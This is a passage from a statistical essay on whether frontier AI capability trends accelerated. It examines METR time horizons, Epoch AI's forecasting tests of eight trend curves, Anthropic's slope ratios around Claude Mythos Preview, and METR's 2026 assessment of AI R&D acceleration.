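That estimate rested on six record-setting models, released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). If the scatter around the line is the same, a slope fitted to those six models is about ten times as uncertain as one fitted to all the record-setting models since 2019. Kwa and colleagues also had some evidence against a change. When they left out the shortest tasks, which take humans a few seconds, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

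OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its time horizon was about 1.5 times as long. A critic pointed out online that horizons growing at this rate would quadruple every seven months instead of doubling. Earlier models had fallen almost exactly on METR's line, but the first model to set a record after METR published the line was an outlier. The critic took this as a sign that METR had overfitted the line.

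METR's side replied that a single horizon can easily be off by a factor of two, or a couple of months, because a company might change its release schedule, for example, or a model might suit METR's testing setup unusually well. They preferred to judge the pace from one or two years of releases.

METR was right about o3. If horizons had kept doubling every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, o3 would have reached about 67 minutes. METR measured 94 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 165. Overfitting was also unlikely, because METR's line had only two coefficients for about a dozen models. A straight line that misses new models because the pace has changed has too few terms.

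The critic later withdrew part of the argument after finding that o3 was close to the trend fitted without GPT-2 and GPT-3. Among the remaining models, the horizon doubled about every 130 days. Dropping old data is an alternative to adding an event term, but the analyst still makes that choice after seeing the scores.

By January 2026, METR had more models and a revised set of tasks:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
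|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The faster pace still held after another year of releases. But the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The size of the speed-up therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

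### One line or two?

A later online reanalysis fitted both a single line and two segments joined at a breakpoint to METR's record-setting models. The two segments had the lower BIC, and usually still did when the analyst repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the models.

One commenter objected that extra coefficients can always improve a fit, for instance by matching the last AI model's data point exactly. The analyst answered that BIC penalizes extra coefficients. Another commenter found BIC arbitrary and suggested starting from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating them with the data.

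BIC can be used for this, at least roughly, because a difference of ΔBIC in favour of two segments multiplies their odds by about exp(ΔBIC/2). If the odds start at 4 to 1 against two segments, a difference of 2.8 makes the odds even, and a difference of 8.7 makes two segments 95% likely. A lower BIC reported without the size of the difference is therefore weak evidence. With 15 models, BIC would favour two extra terms in about 14% of series that follow a straight line, even if the analyst had fixed both terms in advance.

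One commenter with experience of such regressions expected the breakpoint to jump around by several months. The analyst recorded its position in each reduced sample:

| Percentile | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | Start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | Late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | Mid-May 2024 |

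In half of the reduced samples, the estimated break falls within an eleven-week window. This window understates the uncertainty because the samples share most of their models, and so their results differ less than results from fresh data would. For well-behaved statistics, the true standard error is about twice the spread of estimates across such samples, but breakpoints are not especially well behaved, so that ratio may not apply here.

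The window also falls in a gap in METR's series, which has no record-setting model between a GPT-4 version released on 6 November 2023 and GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. A breakpoint in late April is just the point where two trend lines cross when extended into that gap.

Even so, in at least 95% of the samples, the break comes before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, were already on the faster segment.

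Ho and colleagues found a similar breakpoint, April 2024, in their combined benchmark index. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They had set a ratio of 2 as the threshold for detecting an acceleration, so by their own rule they did not detect one. The shortfall is far too small to matter, but a ratio slightly above 2 would not have settled whether progress sped up either.

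Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. It usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% belief to about 72%. They therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations and want other evidence before anyone relies on it.

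The agreement between the two dates is helpful but not independent confirmation. Ho and colleagues' index doesn't use METR's human times, so the break is unlikely to come from how METR measures task length. But both series score many of the same AIs, so if several unusually good models happened to come out in mid-2024, both would bend at the same point.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

The strongest evidence comes from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, because it scored curves on data they had not yet been fitted to. The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, an AI has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

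Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two segments if BIC favours them |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
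| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct), with c > 0 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI ran an expanding-window test on all eight curves. The first windows ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose errors within six months of the cutoff as its main score, which left it one fewer chance to pick a favourable result.

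It also prepared four versions of the data. One kept only record-setters, one kept the main numbered releases from three laboratories, and two converted the records into daily series, because a run of closely spaced releases can otherwise get too much weight. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single trend line for all models predicted best.

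Epoch AI then checked how easily the top-ranked curve could change. It dropped one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data for the daily series, and noted every curve that outranked the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, a single such trial is enough to reach 5%. Several accelerating curves did well by this standard, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but did not settle on a precise rate.

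WeirdML works a little like a placebo series. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't directed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which would explain why progress there did not accelerate. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. If that is why they accelerated, the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in its trend.

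Only two of the eight curves, those that allow a break, can show a slowdown. The study could therefore compare steady growth with acceleration well, but it was a poor test of whether progress was about to level off.

### How did the extra term do on later models?

A simple version of the test can be repeated with the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The single line below is fitted to every record-setting model from GPT-4 onwards, and the reasoning line only to the record-setting reasoning models.

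| Last date in the fit | Line | Points per year | Later record-setters | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | Single | 12.3 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 31 August 2025 | Reasoning | 14.0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 16 April 2026 | Single | 13.2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 16 April 2026 | Reasoning | 13.4 | 2 | 1.8 |

The reasoning line forecast more accurately both times. Fitted to only six models in August 2025, it forecast a score of 162.1 for the release date of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while the single line forecast 158.5. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Both lines use Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, which include revisions that a forecaster in 2025 would not have had.

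By April 2026 the two lines had almost the same slope, because the jump of late 2024 had made the single line steeper. Their forecasts for 1 January 2027 are 167.6 and 168.7, a difference of about one month's progress. The extra term had a larger effect on the apparent precision. The typical residual is 3.3 points for the single line and 1.1 for the reasoning line, and the 95% prediction interval for the next record-setter shrinks from ±7.8 to ±2.8. That record-setter, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 2.3 points above the reasoning line, just inside the narrower interval.

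A series of record-setting models also hides the wait between records. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026, but Epoch AI's fitted trend for reasoning models had risen to about 165 by then.

The change is larger for time horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted a trend to frontier models released before late February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. If horizons double every seven months, that ratio puts the models about a year ahead of the trend.

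Eight misses in the same direction are less surprising than eight heads in a row, because an error in the slope affects every later forecast. But the earlier trend already included the fast models of 2024 and was still too low, which random scatter in a handful of 2024 releases would not explain. Malo and colleagues caution that the choice of models and changes in the tasks may account for some of the gap.

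### What does the reasoning label add?

Epoch AI's split has some of the weaknesses of a post hoc indicator. The speed-up and its rough coincidence with reasoning models were already visible when Epoch AI compared the curves. The expanding windows excluded later scores from each fit, but later knowledge could still influence which curves were compared. An analyst in January 2024 would not have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, which didn't exist yet. The earliest windows also couldn't test that line, because fitting it requires at least two reasoning models.

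The reasoning-model label is easier to defend than most. OpenAI presented its first reasoning models as a new kind of system when it released them, so a forecaster could have set the indicator to 1 that day without waiting for benchmark scores. The indicator also covers many models, so its predictions can be tested on them, unlike an impulse indicator, which covers a single observation.

The reasoning-model label is less useful for finding the cause of any speedup, because several changes happened at about the same time. Every model that has set an overall ECI record since September 2024 is a reasoning model, so among record-setters the label picks out the same models as "released since September 2024".

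The non-reasoning models give a better clue. Epoch AI's line through the ten that set records for their group rises by 6 points a year, but they didn't improve steadily:

| Non-reasoning record-setters | Gain in ECI | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 | 392 days | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10.0 | 324 days | 11.3 |

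Non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up in the spring of 2024. Their later pace is much closer to that of reasoning models, 14 points a year, than to their own earlier pace. This fits the breakpoints around April 2024 and suggests that something other than written-out reasoning was already speeding up progress. Some commenters on the reanalysis suspected reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They noted that the non-reasoning Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been surprisingly good at software engineering.

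The April 2024 split was also chosen after looking at the scores, and the slow early pace depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the early pace would be about 6 points a year and the change in pace would be much smaller.

The starting point matters for the same reason. A line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 2.3 points a year and would have put the frontier at 133 in June 2026, about 29 points too low. Ho and colleagues, whose series goes back further, also extrapolated from September 2024 and underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

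### Could the scale have caused the bend?

A trend can appear to speed up because the measuring scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian studied this problem in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how a task's difficulty for AIs depends on the time it takes humans. The relationship is close to a straight line in the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 25-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one.

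An AI's time horizon h is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability, so f(log h) = ability. It follows that

growth rate of log h = (growth rate of ability) / (slope of f)

If f were a third as steep in one stretch as elsewhere, horizons would grow three times as fast there even if ability kept improving at the same rate. The frontier passed through this stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which overlaps with the apparent speedup in 2024.

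But METR's published horizons largely avoid the problem, because METR assumes a straight-line relationship for each AI, which cuts across the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they shifted and stretched the scale to match, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Any two rising series will have a fairly high R², but METR's horizons are visibly closer to these abilities than to the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated with f. The bend in METR's plot therefore also appears in estimated ability.

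The pace after the flat stretch also suggests that the scale did not cause the speed-up. If it had, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, METR's revised figures rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. Both figures have wide intervals, but a return to seven-month doublings would have given only about 160 minutes.

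Whether progress sped up depends on the scale used to measure it. No analysis can remove that dependence entirely, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line. "Progress sped up" means that the logarithm of task length, or the ECI score, began to rise faster. That matters only if equal steps on the scale mean roughly the same thing at the bottom and the top.

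### The same past, different futures

Even if AI progress did speed up in 2024, a forecaster can't infer from that what happens next. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off to data mostly from models released since 2023. All four match the past about equally well. On the straight line, AIs reach a time horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, with 95% probability. On the quadratic, the range is mid-2028 to early 2032. The curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years.

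This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result. The revised data begin shortly before the suspected break, so they contain little of the slower period. They don't show whether the fast pace is steady, still rising or about to fall. With METR's older models added, the data have a visible kink that smooth curves fit poorly, but the analysis did not include a line with a breakpoint.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a slowdown was just as plausible. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend.

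Later measurements contradict this curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must pass through roughly 100 minutes at its June inflection point and level off near 200. In METR's January 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.5 was well above 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In a review of its modelling choices, METR found that leaving out publicly available tasks lowered that estimate to about 7 hours, which is still more than twice the ceiling.

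The good fit came partly from measuring errors in minutes instead of logarithms. A 20% error on a 160-minute horizon then counts 1,600 times as much as a 20% error on a 4-minute one, so the last few models largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

Their second model is harder to dismiss, and it contains the same group indicator as Epoch AI's split:

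h = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t) × R)

R is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others, and base(t) and reasoning(t) each follow an S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that growth in the base component began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in the reasoning component would begin to slow in June 2026. Their model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, while Epoch AI's split predicts continued growth at the faster rate. An analyst can accept that reasoning models were a real change and still reach either forecast, because R only identifies which models are reasoning models, not how their progress will continue. The pace may also rise again, as a later break in Anthropic's own series suggests.

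The choice of trend greatly changes forecasts of time horizons. Malo and colleagues extended one line fitted to models since 2019 and another fitted to models since 2023. The date when models can do tasks that take a skilled human a month is November 2028 on the 2019 line and September 2027, 14 months earlier, on the 2023 line.

METR's measurements can't yet show whether Ge and colleagues' second model is right. That model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, and METR's series ends with AI models released in April.

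## What can a single outstanding model show? The case of Claude Mythos Preview

A single model far above a trend line shows that the line was too low once, but not whether later models will return to the line, stay above it by a fixed amount, or keep pulling away. Anthropic had this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Judging by the models of the next seven months, Anthropic's progress has probably sped up lastingly, to about twice the earlier pace. It is still unclear whether there was also a one-off jump, and the cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself.

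### The slope ratios of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a limited number of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic introduced a way to track acceleration on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. It fitted two straight segments to the scores and calculated

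slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

Anthropic used only record-setting models, each in its best-scoring configuration. It tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the fits at the two ends of that range, with slopes in points per year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio | Models in the later segment |
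|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3, including Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2, including Opus 4.6 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line would have matched Mythos Preview whatever its score, because no other model came after the breakpoint. The ratio of 4.3 is therefore another way of expressing how large the gain was and how soon it came. Putting the break at Opus 4.5 is barely better, because it leaves the later segment with one residual degree of freedom.

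The ratio is also unstable because only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had waited another month to announce the same model, the later slope would have been about 45 and the ratio 2.9. A model 2 points above the older line would have produced a ratio of about 1.8, so an ordinary deviation from the trend can look like a near doubling of the pace.

Anthropic placed the breakpoints by a mechanical rule, which is better than searching for the most dramatic date. But it introduced the measure with Claude Mythos Preview, after early signs in training that the model would be unusually strong. Ho and colleagues, whose method Anthropic adapted, had found that their method often detected accelerations that weren't there.

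Anthropic ran two checks. It recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it ran an expanding-window test that re-estimated the whole index at each past release date. The second check is well chosen because a bend at Mythos Preview would not set it apart if every new model had looked like a break when it was released. Anthropic gave no figures for either check. It described the ratio as relatively stable when it removed data, yet concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". The direction of the change was probably more reliable than its size. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

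Its greatest worry was the choice of benchmarks, and other measures of the model support that concern. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of how well an AI can build working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that outside estimates of the model's general ECI put it roughly on trend. Todd considered a fluke, catching up with rivals and extra computation as possible explanations for the larger jump on Anthropic's index.

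The error bars on Anthropic's plot cover only part of this uncertainty, because they come from 100 refits that each use a random 80% of the same benchmarks.

### Opus 4.7 falls back to the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at that slope.

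A gap of 5.8 points is large for that series. Assuming the eight models were spread roughly evenly over time, the typical residual would have to be about 1.9 points for the gap to sit at the edge of the 95% prediction interval. Anthropic described the earlier trend as steady, so the residuals were probably smaller than that. But Mythos Preview's score was unusually uncertain, which makes the gap somewhat less surprising.

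Opus 4.7's score fits a one-off jump. If the faster April trend had applied to every new Anthropic model, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 5 points above the older trend line if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, or about 10 points above it if the break is placed at Opus 4.6. The score also fits a group indicator for the Mythos family, whose models are larger than Opus models. The jump would then be permanent for Mythos models and absent from Opus models.

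But Opus 4.7 couldn't settle the matter, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so never entered the record-setting series or affected the slope ratio. Such a series is lopsided because it includes a model far above the trend, which steepens the line, but leaves out a later one that falls back to the trend.

Opus 4.7 also came out too early to show how much Mythos Preview would help later research. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, less than two months before Opus 4.7 came out, so any help it gave would mostly have gone into later models.

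### METR's assessment in November

METR had access to data on those later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal benchmark scores, training records and interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment.

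METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

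The series includes unreleased models under labels such as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) identified one of them, "Model 3 Early", as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

The added models are valuable, but some of them probably overlap with public models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early each share a date with a public model and score within 1.7 points of it. dprkay took each pair to be two versions of one underlying model. If so, each pair gives much less information about the trend than two separately trained models would.

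The internal models matter most for distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview but its pace didn't otherwise change. The later internal models are too far above the older trend line to fit that explanation. Adding them also raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

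Readers can refit the AECI plot, which is public, but they can't check all the evidence behind METR's overall judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR stated that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny says the material that METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

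The plot has two further problems. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise concluded that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

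### A jump, a faster pace, or both?

After METR's report, dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the AECI plot in several ways. One plot has a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay thought this matched the data quite well, but agreed that METR had ruled out a jump alone. If the faster slope instead starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the model, it is 1.69 times the earlier slope.

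The table below uses the April slopes to show how far above Anthropic's older trend each of these descriptions puts the frontier, assuming that a new slope starts from the older line at its breakpoint. Descriptions with a jump use the 5.8 points that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.

| Description | 7 April 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 6 | 6 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the older slope | 6 | 11 |
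| Faster slope since Opus 4.5 (ratio 1.86) | 5 | 12 |
| Faster slope since Opus 4.6 (ratio 4.3) | 9 | 38 |

In April the four descriptions differed by at most 4 points, about the smallest difference that Mythos Preview's uncertain score could resolve. By the end of October, a jump alone was 6 points below a steady faster slope, and the steepest line was 26 points above that slope. A few more models were enough to make both the jump alone and the steepest line unlikely.

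The two middle rows still differ by only about 1 point. Their slopes are 25.3 and 28.8 points a year, so another year would add 3.5 points to the difference. With errors of a point or two in each score, we may not be able to tell which row fits better until well into 2027. The choice between them matters little for a forecast a few months ahead.

dprkay's reason for keeping the jump is that Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at nearly the same time. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. dprkay suggested that this might rule out computation as the cause of the new slope without ruling out a single jump from a larger model.

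The Opus models cast doubt on the idea of a permanent gap between families. dprkay's line through the models below the Mythos family rises by 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those rates can't both last for long, because the smaller family would overtake the larger one. Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain this. Opus models did not stay on the older trend that Opus 4.7 had landed on, so Opus 4.7 was a poor guide to the following six months.

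These refits have the same weakness as other post hoc terms, because dprkay chose which model families to leave out, whether to include a jump and when the new slope began while looking at the plot. Showing several versions side by side helps, since readers can see how the answer changes. dprkay also acknowledged that the bend might be noise that happened to match people's expectations.

### Which April fit came closest?

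The fit with the break at Opus 4.5 did much better. Its later slope was 28.8 points a year, close to the slope of about 29 that dprkay reads from METR's November trend. The fit with the break at Opus 4.6 had a later slope of 67.4, more than twice the slope that followed. Averaging the two slope ratios would have given about 3.1, also above all of METR's estimates.

This comparison is fair only if a point on the AECI meant about the same thing in April and November. Anthropic re-estimates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift or stretch the scale. The older trend offers a rough check. It rose by 15.5 to 15.7 points a year in the Mythos Preview system card and by 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card, although both estimates covered record-setting models up to about the same date. METR's figures imply about 15 points a year (29 divided by 1.9). The scales therefore seem similar, but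 the estimates in the two April cards differ by more than 10%.

Slope ratios are safer to compare because they change only if the scale is stretched unevenly. METR's alternative assumptions do stretch it unevenly, which is why they give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The close match between 1.86 and 1.9 is therefore partly luck. The failure of the 4.3 estimate is more certain, since it is well above METR's range.

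METR's series also contains the three models behind the April slope of 28.8, so some agreement was inevitable. The new information comes from the models after Mythos Preview. With them, the frontier kept rising at about the rate of the three-model line, though it could have slowed to 15 points a year or continued at 67.

An analyst in April had a reason to prefer the earlier breakpoint, because the slope after it was estimated from three models over four and a half months rather than two over two months. This argument is about precision and would have been just as good if Mythos Preview had turned out to be a one-off, and the three-model line could easily have failed too.

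The same problem has already returned. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss and capability trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts end with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scores far above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anyone who puts a new breakpoint just before the November model will again be estimating a slope from one or two points.

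### One break for each laboratory?

In an entry added after METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) gives a different account, arguing that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's did not speed up at the time. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and is also visible on the public ECI. On this view, each laboratory's pace roughly doubled once, rather than the industry frontier's pace doubling twice.

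nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks could have the same cause: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic. An indicator for "reasoning models since September 2024" would then have the wrong date for Anthropic.

Scores that Kaplan published fit the first part of this argument. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists several of them:

| Model | AECI | Pretraining loss |
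|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | 142.5 | about 0.904 |
| o3 | 149 | about 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | about 0.876 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | nearly the same for all three Claude models |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | |

OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year. Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 a year, which is its usual earlier rate. The comparison is rough because only a few shared tests link Anthropic's scores to those of other companies.

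The losses bear on the second part. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. OpenAI's o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and still scored 12 points less. Most of OpenAI's gain on the AECI over this period therefore seems to have come after pretraining, which fits nostalgebraist's explanation. (Each company measures loss with its own code, so the values are not comparable between companies.)

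Anthropic's three Sonnet models also gained 10 points with almost no change in loss, so later training was evidently already helping Anthropic by early 2025, months before its break. The first use of reinforcement learning came too early to explain the break, so nostalgebraist's account works only if the scale or effectiveness of that training changed in late 2025. A company can also shift its measured loss by changing how it trains its models or formats the evaluation, so small differences in loss are weak evidence.

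METR's lower ratio for all developers, 1.4, has at least two explanations, which Globaia summarises in an account of the report. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its later growth was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low. nostalgebraist's account resembles the first explanation. Including OpenAI's fast models of 2024 and 2025 makes the baseline steeper. With a later slope of 29, a ratio of 1.4 implies an earlier slope of about 21 instead of 15.

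Public data up to mid-2026 can also be explained without a second break. The reasoning line fitted to Epoch AI's data in August 2025 came within half a point of Claude Fable 5's score the following June. This supports the view that Anthropic first caught up with a frontier that was already moving quickly. But the public data don't cover the unreleased models, and now that Anthropic is in the lead, its pace could still raise the whole frontier.

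Giving each laboratory its own breakpoint also divides an already short series into shorter ones. Records of how much reinforcement learning each laboratory used would make nostalgebraist's version more convincing if they showed the two increases at the right times, but those records are mostly private.

### What caused the faster pace?

None of these fits can identify the cause. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its technical staff, when surveyed, reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers still need computing time to test their ideas. Some major discoveries initially credited to the model also proved, on closer inspection, to be smaller than claimed.

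METR reached a different view for October 2026. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by then, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The two views are compatible because they concern different periods, but they fit awkwardly with a single faster slope since October 2025. If AI supplied little of the extra pace at first and most of it a year later, while the total stayed constant, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. The pace may instead have risen during 2026, which a line with one breakpoint can't show. dprkay guesses that it was about 1.5 times the older rate for much of the year and has only recently reached 2 times.

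Statements from people inside Anthropic don't settle the question either. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. In informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

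Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be running, or be expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The slope ratio bears only on the first condition, and it depends on the baseline. METR calculated it using the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, and using a faster stretch within that period would give a lower ratio.

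## Do trends in training compute and efficiency depend on a few events?

The exact growth rates depend on a few events, but the finding of rapid growth does not. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, regardless of how analysts treat unusual models. But two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, change one estimate of recent growth from 4.2 times a year to 3.3. Analysts often leave such systems out, which has the same effect on the fitted line as giving each its own event indicator.

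### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only 15 systems in that analysis. OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

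OpenAI's notes give compute figures for 11 of the systems, including the image classifier AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, so its figure follows from AlexNet's. A line through the logarithms of these 12 figures, using the dates of the papers, comes close to OpenAI's trend:

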